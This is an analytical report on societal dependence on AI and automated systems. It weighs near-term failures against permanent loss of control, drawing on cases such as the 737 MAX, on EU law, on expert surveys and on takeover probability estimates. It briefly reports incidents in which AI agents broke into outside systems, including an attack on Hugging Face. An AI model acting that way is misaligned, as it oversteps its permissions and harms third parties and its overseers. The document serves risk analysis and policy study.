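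Some evidence from companies supports them. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) examined organisations in telecoms, defence surveillance, driver assistance, banking and other fields. Those in safety-critical and regulated work limited what AI agents could do, often because a law or industry policy required human oversight. Agents had much more freedom to write software than to run the finished product. Companies could still come to depend on agents that only write software. Even if no agent handles a bank's payments, agents may have written the payment program, and if few employees understand the code, the bank may struggle to repair it without the agents.

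Slow official adoption can also push staff towards unofficial use. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, found that employees used unapproved AI tools to draft and summarise documents while they waited for approved ones. One participant said "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". Staff also used approved software in ways nobody had assessed. Most organisations could do without help drafting documents, but they can't plan a fallback for tools they don't know their staff use.

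Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor use hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as one example of why adoption is slow. Such tools often fail in real hospitals. But hundreds of hospitals were already using the best-known one when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of it in 2021. They found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising an alert for 18 percent of all patients. The hospitals could still ignore its alerts and diagnose sepsis themselves, so they could recover from the mistake of adopting it before they knew how well it worked.

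AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right aims. The group is known for a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. If its forecast is right, people will have only a few years to learn from failures, rather than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Slow institutions can be a problem even if adoption is slow, because an agency that takes 40 years to adopt a system may also take a long time to get rid of it. The newsletter's example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

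### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 is a useful test because people worldwide stopped using an important machine within days. Boeing had given the aircraft a program called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it pointing too steeply upwards. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a similar failure on an Ethiopian Airlines flight killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, European regulators followed a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on 13 March. Airlines parked nearly 400 aircraft, and the FAA did not let the model fly again for 20 months.

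The response to the crashes partly supports Jedlička, because regulators abroad acted without waiting for the Americans, and one government's mistake did not bind the rest. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, by its own estimate, and gave every aircraft maker a reason to avoid repeating Boeing's mistake.

However, after the first crash the FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years. At that rate a few months' wait for the fix may have looked tolerable, but the second crash came 132 days after the first.

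Before the crashes, Boeing also had a financial incentive to avoid simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed such training for the new model, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the crashes with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and argues that an organisation can complete every required safety process and still cause a disaster. Normalisation of deviance occurs when people see a warning sign several times without a disaster and begin to treat it as acceptable. The crews at the imaginary port, who correct each ship's tilt with ballast water, could easily fall into this habit.

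Airlines could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because it made up less than 2 percent of the world's airliners. They cancelled flights, kept older aircraft in service and leased others. The industry kept using flight-control software. Boeing changed the MAX's MCAS software to compare two sensors, and pilots received more training, but the industry did not learn to do without such systems.

Regulators seem to have learned from the delay. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but the FAA still grounded 171 aircraft within a day.

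### Faults that don't look like crashes

Plane crashes are unusually easy to notice because they are rare and each one prompts an investigation. Suppose a scheduling program causes ten extra deaths a year in a hospital where about 1,000 patients would die each year anyway. The yearly total varies by about 32 through chance, since the standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root. After *n* years, the program would have caused 10*n* extra deaths, while the chance variation in the total would have grown to about 32√*n*. The hospital would therefore need about 40 years of records before the extra deaths were twice the chance variation.

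If 100 such hospitals use the program and pool their records, the total includes 1,000 extra deaths in the first year, compared with a chance variation of about 316, so a careful analyst could find the problem quickly. Shared software can therefore make a slow fault easier to detect, provided somebody collects the figures and has something to compare them with. If every hospital adopts the program at once, analysts can compare the results only with earlier years, and patients and treatments change over time.

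### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote of new technologies that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people know what harm a technology does, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Whether people can still pull back depends on whether evidence accumulates faster than the cost of withdrawal. Suppose a technology will do $100 million of harm if the fears about it are correct, and that withdrawing it would prevent all of this harm but cost $5 million at the start. The expected benefit of withdrawal is $100 million multiplied by the probability that the fears are correct.

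| Year | Probability that the fears are correct | Expected benefit of withdrawal | Cost if it rises 50 percent a year | Cost if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $2 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 10% | $10 million | $11 million | $20 million |
| 4 | 40% | $40 million | $25 million | $80 million |
| 6 | 80% | $80 million | $57 million | $320 million |
| 8 | 95% | $95 million | $128 million | $1,280 million |

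If the cost of withdrawal rises by 50 percent a year, withdrawal is worthwhile in years four and six. Before then the evidence is too weak, and by year eight withdrawal is too expensive. If the cost doubles every year, withdrawal is never worthwhile on the evidence available at the time, even though nearly everyone eventually agrees that the technology is harmful. People can improve their chances of withdrawing in time by looking for evidence sooner, as the hospitals could by combining their records, or by keeping a fallback so that the cost rises more slowly. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

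One of his examples was leaded petrol. American companies began selling it in 1923, and refiners and carmakers then designed fuels and engines around it. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. So the world did abandon an entrenched technology, but it took almost a century, and lead damaged the brains of many children in the meantime.

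Ignorance was only part of the problem with leaded petrol. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned against using it then. The companies that sold it questioned the danger and paid for much of the research. Gathering evidence about a technology sooner does little good if the people who profit from it can keep others from acting on that evidence.

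### Permissions that widen with success

Stix and colleagues think economic gain will push societies past the point where caution is enough. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), they advise organisations to control where they use an AI system, which tools it can reach and what it may do with them. For example, a company might let an agent read its accounts but not make payments. Stix and colleagues doubt such limits will last, because each one costs more in lost profit as systems improve, and rivals that relax theirs put pressure on everyone else. Even organisations that start cautiously would widen permissions until they reach what the playbook calls a "state of vulnerability", in which a fault could cause a loss of control.

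A good record makes it too easy to justify giving an agent more work. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments without a mistake. If it got 0.3 percent of payments wrong on average, it would have about a 5 percent chance of such a clean run, so its error rate could plausibly be that high. A company that then lets it make 10,000 payments a day could face 30 wrong payments daily. The company also learns almost nothing from the record about rare faults, or about tasks the agent has never done.

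Stix and colleagues argue that a society in a state of vulnerability will almost certainly have a serious failure eventually, because nobody can prove that a system will never malfunction. This holds if the yearly risk stays the same. With a 4 percent chance of failure every year, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is about 56 percent. But if people started at 4 percent and halved the risk every year by learning from smaller faults, the chance of ever having a failure would stay below 8 percent. So it matters a great deal whether organisations learn faster than they give systems wider permissions.

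The playbook's case on this point is theoretical, and the playbook doesn't measure how permissions change over time. The surveys described earlier found that companies are using more agents, but the share willing to let them change live software on automated checks alone fell sharply in August 2026. Stix and colleagues don't regard the outcome as fixed, and they recommend keeping powerful systems out of the most dangerous uses, along with monitoring and emergency plans.

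### Difficult or almost impossible?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It rates societal dependence on AI as "difficult" to reverse, along with five other developments. It reserves "almost impossible" for another five, such as the release of a catastrophically dangerous model that thousands of people could copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of advanced AI, so one might have expected him to take a gloomier view of dependence.

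But Barnett asks whether governments could stop companies from developing more powerful AI, which is a different problem from switching off systems already in use. He prefers restrictions that let people keep using existing, safer systems, partly because this would make a halt less costly. A hospital could then support a ban on training new models without giving up its software. Switching that software off would be harder, so his rating may be too optimistic for the automation argument. The ratings are also his own judgement, since nobody has yet had to reverse dependence on such systems.

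Barnett expects dependence on AI and the influence of AI companies to reinforce each other. As people rely more on AI, the companies that make it gain influence with governments, which they can use to build further public support. He thinks there will be no clear warning that a point of no return is near, so he wants governments to act early. That would mean taking precautions while the evidence is still weak, which is the part of Collingridge's dilemma that governments find hardest.

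### Does the law keep a way back?

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support their critical or important functions. They must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming their customers. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move their data and services to another supplier or back in-house. The plans must be sufficiently tested and reviewed from time to time.

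This addresses one of the main causes of lock-in, because a bank that rehearses its exit is more likely to find missing skills while it can still replace them. But the act doesn't specify how realistic the test must be, so a bank might only discuss the plan and never move an account. A planned exit also takes months, so it would help little if the supplier failed overnight. DORA separately requires firms to have plans for that case, covering how they will keep the business running and recover its systems, and to test them at least yearly.

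DORA mostly reduces supplier lock-in. A bank could comply fully by moving from one cloud company to another, and it would still be unable to process payments without computers. Exit plans that work for individual banks could also fail if many banks used them at once. If a third of Europe's banks planned to move to the same rival supplier, each plan might work in a test, but the rival might not have capacity for all the banks in the same week. European regulators have some power over this problem because they directly oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. In November 2025 they designated 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

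The EU's AI Act is closer to the automation argument. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

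These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The delay gives developers time to finish technical standards and prepare. It also gives organisations up to 16 more months to build their work around systems that developers weren't required to design for oversight. By contrast, trading firms in the EU have been required since 2018 to be able to cancel all their algorithms' orders.

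### A stop button without a fallback

The pilots of the Ethiopian Airlines flight stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down by using two switches that cut power to the motor moving the aircraft's horizontal tail. But MCAS had already moved the tail a long way, and with the motor off, the pilots had to move it back by turning a wheel by hand. At the aircraft's speed, the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. The flight data suggest that they switched the motor back on to move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

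A stop button is enough by itself if the operation can safely stand idle until somebody has repaired the fault. Otherwise, people need a fallback for the rest of the time:

time a fallback must cover = time to repair the fault − time the operation can stand idle

If the imaginary port can stand idle for two days before the city runs short of food, and the supplier can repair the crane program in six hours, the port needs no crane drivers for that fault. If the repair takes two weeks, the port needs 12 days of manual work. A power grid can't stand idle at all without blacking out its customers, so its operators need a fallback for even the shortest repair.

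Even without a fallback, a stop button can prevent an immediate disaster, such as a crane hitting a worker, and it lets people restart a stuck system. It is least useful against a slow fault like the one the port director chose to tolerate. Article 14 requires a safe halt but doesn't require the port to keep any drivers. Separate EU cybersecurity rules require essential services to plan for continuity, including backups and disaster recovery. A backup can restore a failed computer, but if the program was faulty from the start, the restored copy will have the same fault.

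### The politics of slowing down in 2026

After several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the heads of leading AI companies began to call publicly for slower AI development. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

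Companies rarely ask for limits on their own main product, and some had already acted on their words by temporarily pausing training. But only the promise about evaluators took effect without anyone else's agreement. A company that would slow down only if its rivals did too is like the freight firms that each waited for the others.

Anthropic's policy had moved the other way in February, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The change supports the claim by Stix and colleagues that competition weakens limits. Anthropic may still pause in some cases, since it stopped some of its riskier work in August. But a promise to pause only when ahead is weakest in a close race,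 when pausing alone would be hardest for any company.

A government could make every company slow down at once, but in late September US President Donald Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...* (September 2026).

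These events are fairly good evidence that people notice sudden, dramatic failures, but weaker evidence that they would act on a slow loss of fallbacks. The debate was mostly about developing and releasing new models. Slowing development could give hospitals and ports more time to prepare, but it wouldn't make them keep a fallback.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to addressing that problem. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argue against sweeping restrictions on AI companies, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI differs enough from earlier technologies to justify limits on what companies may release. They want governments to invest instead in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, such as by helping hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software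 before attackers do. They write mainly about misuse, but drills and trained staff would also build resilience against dependence.

They concede that governments have done too little of this. Resilience requires legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to prepare, and they think the US federal government is bad at such work. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, which makes that option tempting even when it would achieve less. Their argument that societies can adapt therefore depends on governments getting better at routine work they have neglected.

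## How likely is permanent loss of control compared with near-term failures?

A hospital can spend money on preparing for next year's ransomware attack or on preserving skills it may need in 30 years. To divide the money sensibly, it needs some idea of how likely each problem is. It can estimate the risk of near-term failures from past ones. But no society has permanently lost control of its critical operations, so estimates of that risk rest on arguments and opinions.

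### What incident counts measure

The best-known count of AI failures comes from the AI Incident Database, a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth, 2026, *TIME*). Its editors recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

The count for 2026 is incomplete. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton (2026) reports 148 from May to July. The editors number entries in the order they add them, so the gap in numbering between the two batches implies another 109 from February to April. That makes 257 in the six months to July, well above the pace of 2025. But entries may be added long after the event. The May to July batch included a group of reports from Kosovo and some older cases that the editors had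 only just worked through. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the editors also keep revising the totals for past years.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that draws on news reports. The monitor's monthly total was 435 at the start of 2026, and its recent average was above 300, according to Help Net Security. The AI Incident Database averaged about 30 incidents a month in 2025. Much of this tenfold difference probably comes from what each one counts. The OECD monitor includes hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. One of its entries from September 2026 is a speech in which China's minister of state security warned about AI.

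Neither count measures how often AI fails per use. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 percent in 2025, but if AI use doubled that year, incidents per use fell by about 22 percent. Journalists also write more about AI than they used to, and the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Most of the recorded incidents also have little to do with critical operations. In one version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the database's entries by cause and type, 51 percent of incidents were intentional, and the systems involved were most often used to make deepfake videos. Only 2 percent happened before a system's release, the category that would include the attack on Hugging Face. Deepfake fraud does real harm, but it is not evidence about whether a power company could run its grid without software. Slow faults like the port's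 weight error seldom appear in the news.

### How often large failures happen

Large computer failures are a better guide to near-term risk. At least five since 2017 have each cost more than $1 billion by published estimates, and none of them began with an AI system. They were the WannaCry and NotPetya malware attacks in 2017, the ransomware attack on the US medical payments company Change Healthcare and the faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024, and the cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025.

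Five such failures in ten years is an average of one every two years. If they happen independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is about 92 percent. Five is a small sample, so the true rate could be lower, but even the lowest plausible rate would put the chance above one half.

Insurers also need estimates for failures larger than any they have paid for. In *Cloud Down* (2018), the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that US businesses would lose roughly $7 billion to $15 billion if a leading cloud provider were offline for three to six days. In 2023 Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That figure is a weighted average of three scenarios, with costs ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16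 trillion.

The average estimated loss is less than 1 percent of what the world produces in five years. A loss of that size would mean a very bad recession for some countries, but the world would recover. These estimates depend on the scenario the modellers chose, so they are more useful for judging how much damage a failure might do than how often one will happen.

The historical record is almost no help in estimating the risk of permanent loss of control. Businesses have used computers for about 75 years without any society permanently losing control of its critical operations. But even if the risk had been 4 percent every year, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of 75 safe years. The same yearly risk would mean about a 71 percent chance of permanent loss of control over the next 30 years. The record is therefore compatible with forecasts ranging from practically zero to more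 likely than not. The risk has probably also changed over time, since for most of those years plenty of people could still do the work by hand.

We can't estimate the chance of a permanent loss of control from the lengths of past outages in the way that engineers sometimes estimate the chance of a huge flood from the sizes of smaller ones. A permanent loss differs from a 15-hour outage in more than length, because it would also require that nothing was left anywhere to help with recovery. No outage so far shows how likely that is.

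### Multiplying the steps

Without a base rate, one can still estimate the scenario's probability by dividing it into steps. The argument has six premises. One of them, that organisations delegate a great deal of work to computer systems, is already true, so five steps remain: the systems work too fast for people to check them, people lose the ability to manage without them, stopping them becomes ruinous, what they do diverges from human interests, and the loss of control is permanent. The probability of the whole scenario is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened.

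Suppose all five steps have the same probability:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the probability of any of the five steps. Someone who thinks each step is rather unlikely, at 0.2, gets about one chance in 3,000 that all five happen. Someone who thinks each is fairly likely, at 0.7, gets about one in six. The second person's estimate for each step is only 3.5 times as high, but multiplying the five estimates together makes the result 525 times as high.

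In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided an AI takeover by 2070 into six steps. He gave the steps probabilities from 40 to 95 percent, which multiplied to about 5 percent for the whole scenario. He later raised this total to more than 10 percent. Reviewers who estimated the same steps arrived at totals from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent.

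Each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose governments and companies are equally likely to turn out careful or careless, and each of five steps has a probability of 0.2 if they are careful and 0.8 if they are careless. Each step taken alone then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying five of these gives about 3 percent. But the correct probability that all five happen is the average of 0.2⁵ and 0.8⁵, or about 16 percent. If the first step happens, governments and companies are probably careless, so the next step becomes more likely too.

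The steps of the automation argument probably have common causes. A government that lets its fallbacks decay may also be slow to notice that a system is doing harm. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, replacing workers leads to both decay and departure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the institutions that prevent a catastrophe may also be the ones people need to recover from one.

Some links between the steps make the scenario less likely. For example, if a system visibly departs from human interests, people have a strong reason to rebuild their fallbacks, which lowers the chance that the loss is permanent. They don't have that reason if the departure is slow and hidden.

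Splitting a scenario into many steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. People rarely give a step a probability of 95 percent, even when it follows almost automatically from the one before. Splitting each of the five steps into three and giving all 15 a probability of 70 percent would lower the total from 17 percent to 0.5 percent, although the scenario had not changed. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump's win does not by itself prove that estimate wrong, but a candidate who survives three stages has probably shown strengths that will help him in the fourth. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

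A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same result. Dependence alone can make a slow system impossible to stop, so the step about speed may not be necessary. Without it, the combined probability rises from 17 to 24 percent if each step has a probability of 0.7, and from 0.03 to 0.16 percent if each has 0.2. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend looking for such alternative routes before claiming that a safeguard has lowered the overall risk, but they give no probability of their own.

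The method is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing a forecast. Two people who arrive at 0.03 and 17 percent can compare their five estimates and may find they disagree mostly about whether a society could rebuild its fallbacks in time.

### What experts believe

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability for loss of control. According to the report, current systems lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help. It appeared in February, five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

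The report describes wide disagreement among experts about loss of control. Some think it is implausible, while others think it is likely or severe enough to deserve attention now. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems would act against the people in charge, and whether people would give them the opportunity. These questions mostly concern systems that escape control through their own actions. The report covers loss of skills and excessive trust in machines separately, as risks to human autonomy. The automation argument falls between these two subjects, because its outcome is permanent but doesn't require any system to resist people.

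AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The median in 2023 was 5 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

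The survey asked about disempowerment only together with extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 wording, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answers 10 percent might be thinking of extinction, disempowerment, or both. He might also be thinking of a hostile takeover. Even if he would count the end state of the automation argument as equally severe, his 10 percent is only an upper limit on how likely he thinks that end state is. If he imagines people living comfortably among machines they can't switch off, he may not count this outcome at all.

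The wording of survey questions can change the answers in illogical ways. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median was 10 percent, twice that for the broader question about any AI cause. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, but mentioning a cause may have made it easier to imagine. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 as the date when all occupations could be automated.

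Respondents may also differ from researchers in general. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10 percent replied. Its researchers think the sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

Other groups give very different answers. Asked almost the same question, the audience at a public Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among researchers in 2023. However, people who attend an event about AI catastrophe are likely to be worried about it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put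 it at 10 percent or more. The organisation that ran the interviews found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, whose essay on measurable targets supports part of the automation argument, now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

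Questions about extinction or takeover do not measure the automation scenario, which requires neither deaths nor a system that seeks power. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That question does not measure the automation scenario either.

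### Experts on near-term risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to comparing different risks on one scale. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra precautions. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest chance, at 21.5 percent. With practical and affordable precautions, the estimate fell to 12 percent.

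"Catastrophe" here includes more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or social harm on a similar scale, such as lasting authoritarian rule. A failure that cost about 19 times what the CrowdStrike outage cost large US companies would qualify, even if everything worked again a month later. The term therefore covers both recoverable and permanent disasters. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as beliefs, not real-world frequencies, and warn against adding up the percentages for the 18 risks, because the same events could cause several of them.

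The category closest to dependence, "overreliance & unsafe use", came eighth when the experts chose their three greatest concerns but only twentieth for severity, perhaps because they expect reliance on AI to do modest harm before 2030. The rankings don't show what they expect by 2060, when many of the people who remember the old methods will have retired.

AI researchers in general also worry more about familiar harms than about loss of control. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought the spread of false information by AI over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A person can think a disaster has a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that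 is already happening.

### Comparing the two risks

| | Near-term failures | Permanent loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Almost certain to happen again | Unknown, and not zero |
| Severity | Usually up to billions of dollars, sometimes with deaths, and perhaps trillions in the worst case | Anything from comfortable dependence to ruin for everyone |
| Reversibility | Services return in hours to months, but the dead and some data do not | None, by definition |
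| Evidence | Incident records, company accounts and official inquiries | Observations of the early steps, arguments and opinions about the later ones |
| Time left to act | The next failure could come tomorrow | Perhaps decades, but fallbacks become more expensive to rebuild |

Near-term failures are more likely than permanent loss of control, and the evidence for them is stronger. Permanent loss matters more only if one gives enough weight to its permanence. A simple calculation of expected loss shows how much that weight can affect the ranking.

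Suppose a near-term disaster that would cost $1 trillion has a 50 percent chance of happening, so its expected loss is $500 billion. Suppose also that permanent loss of control would cost people $1 trillion every year, or about 1 percent of what the world now produces. The two probabilities below come from the five-step calculation.

| Years of loss counted | Expected loss at 0.03% | Expected loss at 17% |
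|---|---|---|
| 10 | $3 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 50 | $16 billion | $8.4 trillion |
| 1,000 | $320 billion | $168 trillion |
| 10,000 | $3.2 trillion | $1,681 trillion |

If the probability of permanent loss of control is 17 percent, it is a bigger risk than the near-term disaster for anyone who counts more than three years of losses. If the probability is 0.03 percent, people who agree on every probability can still rank the two risks differently, depending on how much the distant future matters to them. Someone who counts 50 years of losses would rank the near-term disaster about 31 times higher, while someone who counts 10,000 years would rank permanent loss about six times higher.

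Economists usually count future losses for less than present ones. If each year counts for 3 percent less than the year before, losing $1 trillion a year forever is equivalent to losing about $33 trillion today. At a probability of 0.03 percent, the expected loss is only about $11 billion, and extra years cannot raise it above $500 billion. The ranking reverses only if the yearly reduction is below about 0.06 percent. Many philosophers think a person's welfare should count equally whenever they live, which would make the reduction close to zero, apart from an allowance for the chance that humanity dies out for other reasons.

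The $1 trillion a year is the weakest number in this calculation. If the systems continued to serve people well, the harm might be small, and some people would accept it in return for the benefits. Others would consider the loss of self-government a great harm even if everyone stayed rich. If the systems stopped producing enough food, the harm would be far greater than $1 trillion a year.

A government can sometimes address both risks with one measure. Keeping crane drivers on call prepares a port for a cyberattack next month and also makes permanent dependence less likely. Other measures help with only one risk. A spare data centre, for example, shortens outages but doesn't preserve manual skills.

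### Do failures add up or get repaired?

The comparison so far has treated near-term failures and permanent loss of control as separate risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that near-term failures can lead to permanent loss. She calls the usual view of AI catastrophe "decisive", meaning that a superintelligent system causes it in a sudden and overwhelming event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

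Her alternative is "accumulative" risk. Harms that nobody would call existential, such as manipulation, surveillance, security breaches and economic disruption, gradually weaken a society until it crosses a critical threshold. A shock it could once have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. For instance, if people can't agree on what has happened because of faked videos, they will find it harder to agree that a system is failing and should stop.

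Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly people repair the damage:

resilience next year = resilience this year − damage + repair

Suppose the largest shock a society can survive is initially size 100. If failures lower that limit by three points a year and repairs restore two, the limit falls to 60 after 40 years. If repairs restore three, it stays at 100. A small yearly shortfall in repairs can therefore become dangerous, even though no single year looks alarming. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, identifies the same danger in gradual disempowerment, where no single change appears catastrophic.

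Kasirzadeh establishes that such a route is possible without a superintelligent machine, but only if the harms last and make one another worse. There is good evidence that people often repair faults after a disaster. US exchanges adopted price bands after the flash crash, and Boeing made MCAS compare two sensors. If every large failure leads to repairs like these, repeated small disasters might protect a society from a permanent one.

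However, the repairs in those cases made the automatic system more reliable but did little to restore people's ability to work without it. A society can therefore become more dependent on a system as it fails less often. Suppose a hospital's records system used to fail twice a year and now fails once in ten years. Patients are safer in almost every year. But nurses who used to practise on paper twice a year now have little reason to learn how, so a rare failure could do more harm than the old ones did. Fewer incidents would then look like progress on both risks, even though fewer people could work without the system.

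Moon and Boudreaux propose two measurements that could reveal this. Organisations could track how many of the decision-makers whose agreement settles an issue are still human, and assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they needed to. For the port, this might mean recording each year how many containers its staff can move by hand in a day. If that number falls while outages become rarer, the repairs are not reducing dependence.

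### Do long-run warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a possible cause of human extinction, about present harms such as discrimination and false information, or about AI's benefits. Participants then rated how worried they were about various risks.

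People who read about extinction became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. In every group, participants were more concerned about present harms than about distant catastrophes. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also tested campaign messages and found that public concern rose more when the messages mentioned present threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than when they mentioned extinction. Someone who wants public support for keeping fallbacks might therefore do better to talk about hospitals that couldn't get blood test results than about permanent loss of control.

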